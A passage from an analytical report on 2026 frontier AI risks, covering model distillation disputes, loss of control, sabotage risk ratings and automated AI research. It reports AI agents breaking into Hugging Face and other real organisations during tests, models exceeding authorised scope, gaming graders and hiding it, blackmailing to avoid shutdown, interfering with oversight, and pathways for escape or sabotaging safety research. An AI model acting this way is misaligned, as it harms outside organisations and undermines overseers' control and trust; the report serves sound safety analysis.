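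The last premise is true when the student model's developer publishes its weights, as many Chinese developers do. Just Security also cites the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, which found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. But those contracts do not show that the military benefited from skills copied from other models. Distillation adds to the danger mainly if it makes a freely available model more capable, or makes one available sooner, leaving defenders less time to prepare.

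The US government has tried to treat copying a model and publishing one as separate issues. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the administration defending open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of theft. That position is consistent as trade policy, but it leaves much of the safety problem unsolved, because people can misuse an openly published model even if its maker copied nothing.

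### Motives and double standards

Developers have a commercial reason to object to copying. They spend billions of dollars training models and recover the money by selling access, so a cheap copy threatens their income. Anthropic's terms restrict competitors everywhere, including those with excellent safeguards, so the terms protect its business as well as public safety. Anthropic also used the February disclosure to argue for export controls on chips, which would hold back the same competitors. The accusations may still be true, but these commercial interests are a good reason to ask for the missing data on dangerous abilities.

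Critics also point out that US developers trained their models on other people's work without asking. Elon Musk accused Anthropic of stealing training data on a massive scale, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who noted the irony. Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts, that copyright owners can sue US developers in US courts, and that the government has a separate interest in national security. This reply defends the government against the charge of hypocrisy better than it defends the developers, who still have to explain why rivals should need permission to train on their models' text when they themselves trained on other people's work without permission.

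The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment on the June letter when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Their silence doesn't amount to an admission, but it leaves their side of the evidence unknown.

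China's commerce ministry answered on September 9, calling the US claims groundless and distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide. It did not address the alleged fraud. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run Global Times, add that the US advisory provided no evidence and that, according to the ministry, many US companies had distilled Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* cites a claim of at least one such case, in which the US company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. Moonshot had published that model's weights, however, so Thinking Machines would not have needed false accounts.

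### When a model reproduces copyrighted work

Authors and publishers make the opposite complaint, that developers' models copy from them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The authors had accused it of downloading the books from pirate libraries to train its models. The dispute was about how Anthropic obtained the books, and the settlement does not show how often Claude repeats passages from them.

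A model can reproduce a passage almost word for word if it memorised the text in training. This is closer to ordinary copyright infringement than distillation is, because copyright protects a work's wording rather than its author's skill. A student model that learns to solve problems as Claude does may never repeat one of Claude's sentences. US copyright law also requires a human author, so it may not protect Claude's answers at all.

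In system cards, developers address reproduced text with refusals and filters. OpenAI's 2024 card for GPT-4o, for example, describes training the model to refuse requests for copyrighted content and adding filters to block music in its voice mode. None of the frameworks compared earlier sets a capability threshold for this harm, which falls well short of their definitions of severe or catastrophic damage. The settlement exceeded the $1 billion in losses that California's act uses to define a catastrophe, but the act does not cover copyright infringement. The EU's Code of Practice covers copyright and its four systemic risks in separate chapters.

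## Loss of control over a model

Loss of control starts with the model's own behavior, unlike the harms covered so far, which usually start with a person who misuses, steals or copies a model. OpenAI defines it as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, including cases where the model evades the controls of its developer or a user.

In tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude broke into organisations that nobody had asked it to attack. The GTG-1002 spies also used Claude to break into organisations, but they chose the targets themselves. The damage might look much the same to a victim in both cases. Closing a user's account would stop the spies, but it would not stop a model from attacking organisations that nobody had asked it to attack.

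### When a model counts as misaligned

Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue aims or take actions its developer did not intend. It can lead to loss of control, but often does not. For example, a model that falsely claims to have tested a program is misaligned, but people are still in control if an engineer notices and corrects it.

Anthropic's August 2026 definition of misalignment covers processing that is unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, or that conflicts with the model's "constitution", the company's written account of how Claude should behave. According to thezvi, the definition leaves out honest mistakes and failures of skill. He relays an objection from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that a careless model could start a group of other agents that go on to do harm, and the model itself would not count as misaligned under this definition.

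The Effective Altruism Forum post *when is misalignment just a bug* gives a broader definition of misalignment. It considers an AI system aligned if the system reliably does what the people in charge of it intend, respects the limits they set, and does not merely optimize the measure they gave it. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to make a program pass all its tests by morning, and the agent deletes the tests that fail. The agent is misaligned under this definition regardless of what it understood, while under Anthropic's the answer depends on whether it knew that the engineer wanted a working program.

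### Ability and inclination

OpenAI sorts models into three largely exploratory tiers for loss of control.

| Tier | Skill at ordinary work | Skill at deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable on complex tasks, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow tests that prompt it heavily |
| 2 | About as good as an expert on long, complex tasks | Can reliably avoid detection across a variety of tests |
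| 3 | Better than the best experts on most complex projects, and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

These tiers measure ability. Some of OpenAI's examples describe what a model can do when people instruct it or give it an incentive, so a model with no inclination to deceive anyone could still be in Tier 2. The tiers also combine skill at programming with skill at hiding actions, which may not develop together. A model that programs very well but hides its actions badly does not clearly belong in any tier.

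Google DeepMind's equivalent is the Stealth and Situational Awareness level. A model reaches it when it knows enough about its own situation, and is good enough at getting around basic oversight, that Google cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control" without added protections. This threshold is also based on ability, but once a model reaches it, Google DeepMind can accept the risk if its safeguards are good enough or if the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Google repeats this assessment periodically and includes high-risk internal uses, where a misaligned model could do harm before release.

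Anthropic calls its category "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and considers a model's ability, its inclination and how an organisation uses it. The threat is that a model with powerful access tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways. A model could underperform broadly on safety research or undermine particular projects. It could help future misaligned models through hidden flaws in code or through their training data. It could escape to outside computers or keep running inside the company without permission, and it could interfere with research at another AI developer or with decisions in a major government.

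A developer needs to know both how able a model is to commit sabotage unnoticed and how inclined it is to try. In an invented example, two models each do 10 million tasks for a company. Model A attempts sabotage in one task in a million and escapes notice half the time, so about 5 of its 10 attempts succeed. Model B attempts sabotage in one task in a thousand but escapes notice only once in 10,000 attempts, so about one of its 10,000 attempts succeeds. A developer that measured only inclination would rate B a thousand times worse, although A does more damage. Measuring only ability would also mislead, because A would be rated as dangerous even if it never attempted sabotage.

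A model's inclination is harder to measure when the model rarely acts on it. A developer that ran Model A through 10,000 realistic tests would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one attempt. Measurement is harder still when a model recognises tests, because it may behave differently in them.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has published a rating for this risk since October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed Claude Opus 4. At the time, Anthropic knew of no other frontier developer that had published a complete argument of this kind.

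| Date | Main models assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, "Model 2" | Low |

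The pilot relied on the findings that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident in both findings but did not consider them sufficient alone, so they also analysed each of the main pathways. Anthropic's internal reviewers and METR agreed with the rating but doubted some of the evidence and reasoning. The exercise led Anthropic to change its training so that a model's written reasoning would better reflect what it was doing.

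The February report explained that, for this rating, Anthropic gave priority to sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. If that chance were 2%, for example, sabotage that raised it to 3% would qualify, even if nobody were hurt that day. Anthropic considered such sabotage very unlikely where people closely review a model's work, but highly plausible where models routinely run important technical work with very little oversight.

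In April, Anthropic kept the "very low" label for Mythos Preview while acknowledging that the risk was higher than before. In June, the summary of the Mythos 5 system card initially listed the risk as "low", but Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" on June 25 to match the main text. Seven weeks later, the company adopted the "low" label.

The August assessment also covered Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily inside the company for programming and other work. Not releasing Model 2 protects against misuse by customers, but does little to reduce the risk of losing control of the model, most of which comes from internal use.

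### The argument behind the August rating

Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm it should expect from misaligned models after safeguards have done their work. It divides misalignment into the kinds it already knows about and the kinds it does not. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, meaning that it appears in a broad range of situations and should turn up in training or tests. It can also be context-dependent, meaning that it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind:

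risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it exists × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

thezvi accepts this equation but calls it an accounting identity, which is useful only to someone who can estimate the terms. Anthropic supports its estimates with eight claims:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without being noticed.
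2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe and context-dependent misalignment is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
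7. The eight pathways cover the threat well enough.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody has deliberately engineered is low.

Anthropic acknowledges that most of the other claims depend on the one about covert capabilities. If models cannot hide sabotage well, observing none is good evidence that there is none. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens if that claim is wrong. In each calculation, the percentages are the chance that the misalignment exists, the chance that it would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and the chance that nothing stops it.

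| Kind of misalignment | If models hide badly | If models hide well |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 0.05% × 20% = 0.01% | 100% × 0.05% × 80% = 0.04% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 10% × 1% × 20% = 0.02% | 20% × 1% × 80% = 0.16% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.5% × 10% × 60% = 0.03% | 5% × 10% × 90% = 0.45% |
| Total | 0.06% | 0.65% |

The total rises about elevenfold because the chance of undetected misalignment and the chance that safeguards fail increase together. Anthropic's evidence for the claim is that its models do poorly in tests of hidden reasoning and disguised actions. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less so. Anthropic also lists the claim among its limitations, since models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

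Anthropic has more varied evidence against pervasive misalignment. It cites its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of how they behave. It concludes that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", though each of these four arguments alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them this way is legitimate if they are independent, but at least two are not, because the record of earlier models and the tests of current ones are both reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed a problem.

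Anthropic is less confident about context-dependent misalignment, and thezvi considers its arguments there weak. He doubts that this kind is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment, because the triggering context could be a chance to gain a lot by misbehaving. He also doubts that safeguards would stop it. Anthropic argues that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, so the company would catch at least one. But staff already see and tolerate some minor misbehaviour, and thezvi questions whether a serious attempt would stand out from it.

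A more basic problem with the sixth claim is that safeguards that depend on detection are unlikely to stop pervasive misalignment if the people and systems looking for it have already missed it. Anthropic says only that these safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work, and even that may be too optimistic.

thezvi rejects the claim that the eight pathways are sufficient. Anthropic wrote the list and prepared an answer to each item, so those answers show little about how it would cope with a danger it had not expected. He also finds an inconsistency in the arithmetic. Anthropic believes that its arguments probably still support an overall rating of "very low", yet it rates the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low". A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall rating should be at least "low" if the word means the same thing in both places. thezvi would lean towards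 "medium", although he notes that none of these labels has a strict definition.

### Why Anthropic raised the rating

In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the higher rating to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The company had become less sure of its own argument, but it did not claim to have found a more dangerous model.

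That was a reasonable response, because the incidents raised doubts about whether Anthropic would notice misbehaviour. thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations during tests, and that the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Test runs are not direct evidence about ordinary work inside the company, but Anthropic overlooked real break-ins in its own records, so it has less reason to be reassured when it finds nothing elsewhere.

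In October, METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it describes as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, summarises METR's verdict as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. For the 2025 pilot, METR had seen evidence beyond what the report contained, so it had less evidence to work with in 2026, when the models were more capable and Anthropic was less certain. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

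### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity evaluation and had not asked them to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible.

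METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them (58%) joined the attack. With so many involved, OpenAI could not dismiss the attack as one agent's freak behaviour. However, the 700 did not decide independently, because a plan that one agent proposed could spread to the rest.

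Neither METR's explanation nor OpenAI's suggests an aim beyond the evaluation. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be to understand how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that OpenAI similarly described models that had become focused on solving the evaluation and tried to get information about it.

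Poor containment and a lack of monitoring explain how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them attacked a company that was not part of their task. thezvi adds that most of the harm was incidental, including accidental damage to OpenAI's training process that could have affected safety research as badly as deliberate sabotage.

### Anthropic's four break-ins

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and reports that harmful code published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus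 4.6.

In all four cases, the model had to attack targets in what it was told was a simulation without internet access. The same outside partner built all the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, which is standard in such tests.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins, or one in 47,000. The rate may have been higher among runs that were actually connected, because Anthropic says only that access was possible, though thezvi treats all of those runs as having had open access. At one in 47,000, a developer that ran 5,000 tests would have had about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case.

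That search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth break-in while collecting material for METR. It then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Claude found the same four cases and no others as serious. Finding all four again is a useful but small check on the method. The scan looked only for internet access, so it provides little evidence about misbehaviour that stays inside a company's own systems. Anthropic still planned to assess a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

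According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October that it had found no evidence of models pursuing goals beyond their tasks, coordinating with other agents or trying to evade oversight. It still suspended certain evaluations and some of its higher-risk training.

The misconfiguration explains more here than it does at OpenAI, because somebody had given the models false information. A model that believes it is in a simulation may attack a real company without intending harm. But the sessions involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and in one, the model gained administrator access and reached a person's private information. A careful human tester who came across a stranger's data would stop and ask whether the target was real. Whether the misconfiguration excuses each model therefore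 depends on what it believed when it went further, and the false statement in its original instructions does not settle that.

Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but later walked the letter back. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin quotes the letter in a list of complaints that thezvi reproduces. How blame is divided between developers, their partners and their models may also matter in court, since *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) mentions new loss-of-control lawsuits against AI companies.

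### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company dropped the plan in September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In such tests, a model has a task and limits on what it may do to complete it. A model could break those limits because it pursued the task too zealously or because it had some other aim, and the finding alone does not establish which.

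A misconfigured test is unlikely to be why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI could have fixed the test and run it again. Giving up a planned release suggests that OpenAI thought the fault was in the model. Its tiers for loss of control would not have required this decision, because they measure what a model can do, whereas the reported problem with Astra was that it tended to exceed its instructions.

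### Over-eager or more generally misaligned?

The evidence about motive suggests that these models were over-eager to complete a task. OpenAI's agents were trying to understand how the test scored them, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned work. The dissertation *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* shows that an agent can start to push harder towards its objective and cause harmful side effects even if training does not reward it for doing so. This can happen when the agent's actions change its surroundings and the results feed back into its next steps.

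An experiment in Anthropic's August report, which thezvi describes, offers more direct support. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to maximise its score by any available means. The model then did the same in new settings if it had some idea that it was being graded, and it often tried to hide this when researchers said they would check. When nothing suggested grading, it behaved well and showed no sign of broader misalignment. A model that otherwise seems aligned can therefore have a strong drive to score well, which is close to what METR found at OpenAI.

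Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond hacking tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put frontier models in simulated high-stakes jobs and found that some covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later results. The same researchers had previously reported that models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. In its October filing, Anthropic acknowledged that AI models, including its own, had tried to interfere with the systems that grade or oversee them.

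The simulations show that models can misbehave in many settings, but not how often they do so in ordinary work. Some models in the study helped with fraud while others coached whistleblowers, which is hard to attribute to a single hidden goal. The results fit misalignment that varies with context better than a coherent plan.

On the present evidence, over-eagerness is the better explanation of the break-ins, but over-eagerness can itself be a form of misalignment. Under the broader definition, a model that breaks into a company to improve its score is misaligned because it pursued the score at the expense of what people intended. It is also misaligned under Anthropic's definition if it understood that the company was real. An agent with this tendency could also be dangerous inside a developer, where it might interfere with a safety check simply because the check kept it from finishing a task.

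Anthropic's threat model does not fit this kind of harm well. The February version included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", but the August version excludes honest mistakes. If the models in Anthropic's tests believed they were in a simulation, the break-ins were honest mistakes and fall outside the risk Anthropic was rating. The break-ins justify a higher rating only if Anthropic is unsure of that explanation, or if they show that Anthropic could miss something worse. thezvi finds many of the eight pathways "cartoonish" in the villainy they require, compared with what happened at OpenAI.

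The two explanations also call for different remedies. If models attack outsiders only because a test is badly sealed or its limits are unclear, developers can seal the tests and state the limits plainly. That would not be enough for a model that ignores limits it has understood. GPT-6.1 Astra is the most worrying of the three cases in this respect, because OpenAI had set a scope for the model but could not rely on the model to stay within it.

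## Automation of AI research

Developers list a model's skill at AI research as a danger, although it harms nobody directly, because it could bring every other dangerous ability sooner than people can prepare for it. Suppose a team needs nine months to build protection against each new dangerous ability. The team can keep up if models gain one a year, but if models start to gain one every three months, the team falls further behind with each one.

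OpenAI warns that such an acceleration could leave its current oversight unable to identify new risks, including the loss of human control over the system. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, as quoted by thezvi, describes a scenario in which an authoritarian government's self-reinforcing lead in AI gives it a sudden advantage in war and surveillance. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the safety policies of Microsoft and Amazon also cover self-improving AI.

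### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that models can do most research work, and that this work is what limits progress. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists other possible limits: new ideas may get harder to find, developers may have to retrain each model from scratch, and experiments may need too much computing power. It argues that none of these is decisive and that a period of dramatically faster progress is a real possibility.

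Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement helps produce the next one by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding it. Otherwise, automation gives progress a single boost and the pace settles down again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the extreme case, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable.

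The argument also assumes that dangerous abilities come with general progress, which seems more likely for hacking than for biology. Its most debatable assumption is that safeguards will lag behind, because a model that speeds up research could speed up safety research too. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of that used for research driven by AI. Automation was therefore not crowding out safety work that week. But faster AI research will not make legislators, outside reviewers or the people who install software updates work faster. The forum post also warns that the acceleration might come just when existing alignment techniques stop working.

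### The thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI each define their highest level by two conditions, either of which is enough.

| Level | Condition based on ability | Condition based on pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model's impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a high-performing mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
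| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Progress in aggregate AI capabilities doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further |

OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation, and a step of that size would have to take about four weeks. Anthropic requires the rate of progress to be twice what it would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Google DeepMind has separate levels for accelerating AI research and for automating it, and recommends stronger security for automation.

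In February 2026, Anthropic's policy described the doubling as two years of 2018–2024 progress compressed into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant doubling the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities, which is much harder.

A July revision also clarified that Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI only offset a slowdown, because the existing trend might continue. Suppose that ideas become so hard to find that progress would fall to half its old rate, but AI tools bring it back up. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, yet models are improving no faster than before. This rule is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway progress. But a company could get half its progress from AI without crossing the threshold, and Anthropic concedes that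 earlier thresholds might be sensible.

Anthropic's March 2025 policy included a lower threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level research. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. The current policy has no such threshold. Its removal matters less than it might, because the main consequence of crossing it was a written case about the risks of misalignment, which Anthropic now publishes anyway.

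Crossing the current threshold would also require Anthropic to get an outside review of any Risk Report from which it had cut important information. If Anthropic were clearly ahead of every competitor at that point, it would have to delay development as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. OpenAI requires stronger security at its High threshold, and at its Critical threshold it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

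### Twice the output without twice the progress

In Anthropic's policy, the example of an ordinary year of progress is one in which computing power triples and algorithmic efficiency (how much developers get out of the same computing power) also triples. The combined effect is equivalent to 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. If the rate of progress doubled, two such years would fit into one, and the gain would be 9 × 9 = 81 times.

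The rest of this example is invented. Researchers work on a project for four weeks, then wait six weeks for experiments to run on a fixed share of the company's chips, so the project takes ten weeks. An AI assistant lets the researchers work twice as fast, which cuts their part to two weeks and the project to eight. They now finish 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 times as many projects a year. If each project improves algorithmic efficiency by the same percentage, the yearly improvement rises from 3 times to 3^1.25, or about 3.9 times. Computing power still grows threefold, so the total yearly gain is about 11.8 times. Algorithms and computing power contribute equally, so overall progress is (1.25 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.125 times as fast as before, an increase of only 12.5% even though the researchers work twice as fast.

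| Case | Length of a project | Efficiency gain per year | Total gain per year | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 10 weeks | 3× | 9× | 1.00 |
| Output doubles | 8 weeks | 3.9× | 11.8× | 1.13 |
| Output quadruples | 7 weeks | 4.8× | 14.4× | 1.21 |
| Researchers' part takes no time | 6 weeks | 6.2× | 18.7× | 1.33 |
| Output doubles and projects need half the experiments | 5 weeks | 9× | 27× | 1.50 |
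| Anthropic's threshold | 3.3 weeks | 27× | 81× | 2.00 |

Even if researchers worked instantly, the pace of progress would fall well short of doubling. gentic.news reports that in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was about four times the output with Mythos Preview, which is close to the quadrupled case. Even if that estimate is right, the pace of progress may have changed only modestly.

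Better judgement could loosen the limit, since a researcher who picks the right experiment first needs fewer chips. gentic.news also reports a test in which models proposed the next step in real research sessions. The best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If that trend holds for expensive experiments, the fifth row becomes more realistic than the second.

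Human code review can be a bottleneck in AI research, as can computing power. Claude now produces so much code that human review of it has become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company could remove that constraint by having models review the code, but people would then know less about what the models had built.

Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning of much larger gains. Its August report, as thezvi quotes it, describes the most acute danger as a gain of a thousand to ten billion times within one year. At the ordinary rate of 9 times a year, such gains would take about three to ten years. OpenAI's Critical level is five times the pace of 2024, or five years of progress in one, which falls within the same range.

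### METR's review of the February report

By February 2026, most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability were too easy for Opus 4.6. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge how close the model was to automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish this.

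Employees answering the survey judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%.

Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It objected that employees might feel pressure to give reassuring answers in these conversations, and that Anthropic had followed up only on answers that implied more risk. The survey's wording may also have encouraged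 reassuring answers, because it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

METR also doubted that the employees could make such estimates well, because it had found in earlier randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity that people are poor judges of how much AI changes their own work. The same doubt applies to the poll of 130 staff.

METR's broader objection, which a better survey would not have answered, was that Anthropic had argued only against full automation. Progress could still become dramatically faster if people chose the direction while models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early sign of automation in other fields, but wanted Anthropic to argue for this explicitly.

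METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and months of public use had produced no credible account of the model automating a dangerous field of research. This reasoning would be of little help with Model 2, which has not been released to the public.

The review led to small corrections at most. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five employees had never answered the question directly. METR called this a significant issue in its original review. It dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence and add that the software improvements in the question were only "modest". Its criticisms of the survey's design and of the focus on full automation appear in both versions.

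### Anthropic's August assessment

In August, Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", though ai.rud.is thought the company seemed noticeably less sure of it. Anthropic said it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios).

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports the company's main argument, that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic also tracks an index of its models' general ability. According to thezvi, recent Opus models followed the trend set by earlier models, while the Mythos models were several months ahead of it. Anthropic believes that AI's help did not cause this jump. Outsiders cannot test that belief, although the pace condition depends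 on such judgements about causes.

The August report also includes a harder test, CoBench, in which a model must find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic left out the tasks that Mythos Preview could do reliably. It thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
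| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's mark for replacing research staff | 85% |

Model 2 is well short of the 85% mark but has covered about a quarter of the distance to it from Mythos Preview's score. The older Mythos Preview scored higher than Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had removed the tasks that were easiest for Mythos Preview, so the scores do not simply follow general ability. Diagnosing a known problem is only part of research, and a model could reach 85% without being able to choose a good research question. thezvi agrees that Claude cannot yet replace Anthropic's researchers, but notes that a substantial number of Anthropic's engineers now think Claude might fully replace junior employees within several months.

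Anthropic also looked for acceleration in other fields, because its threshold is meant to cover research in areas such as energy, robotics and weapons, but it found limited evidence. One person it interviewed estimated that AI had sped up robotics research by 10%, and physical work still limited the pace of biotechnology research.

### The 26% figure and OpenAI's research intern

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from a prototype index based on internal work records, including Slack messages. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude counts as leading a task at AL4, where it can complete most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large portions under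 close direction. According to Mint, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

In the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figure is good evidence that the division of labour has changed quickly, but it measures who does the work rather than how fast models improve. In the invented example, projects would still take six weeks even if Claude led everything the researchers do. The share could also rise because Claude takes on many small jobs that nobody bothered with before.

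The same disclosure bears on whether oversight can keep up. Mint reports that in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or at least 20,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passed about 50 to people. Humans looked at only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, so they already depend on other AI systems to select what they review.

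Early that month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

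An intern sounds more junior than the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's High threshold, so a model that matches an intern may not meet that threshold. But the threshold depends on the model's total impact, and many AI interns working day and night might help a researcher as much as one experienced engineer. Counting the tasks they complete would not show whether they do.

### Private measurements

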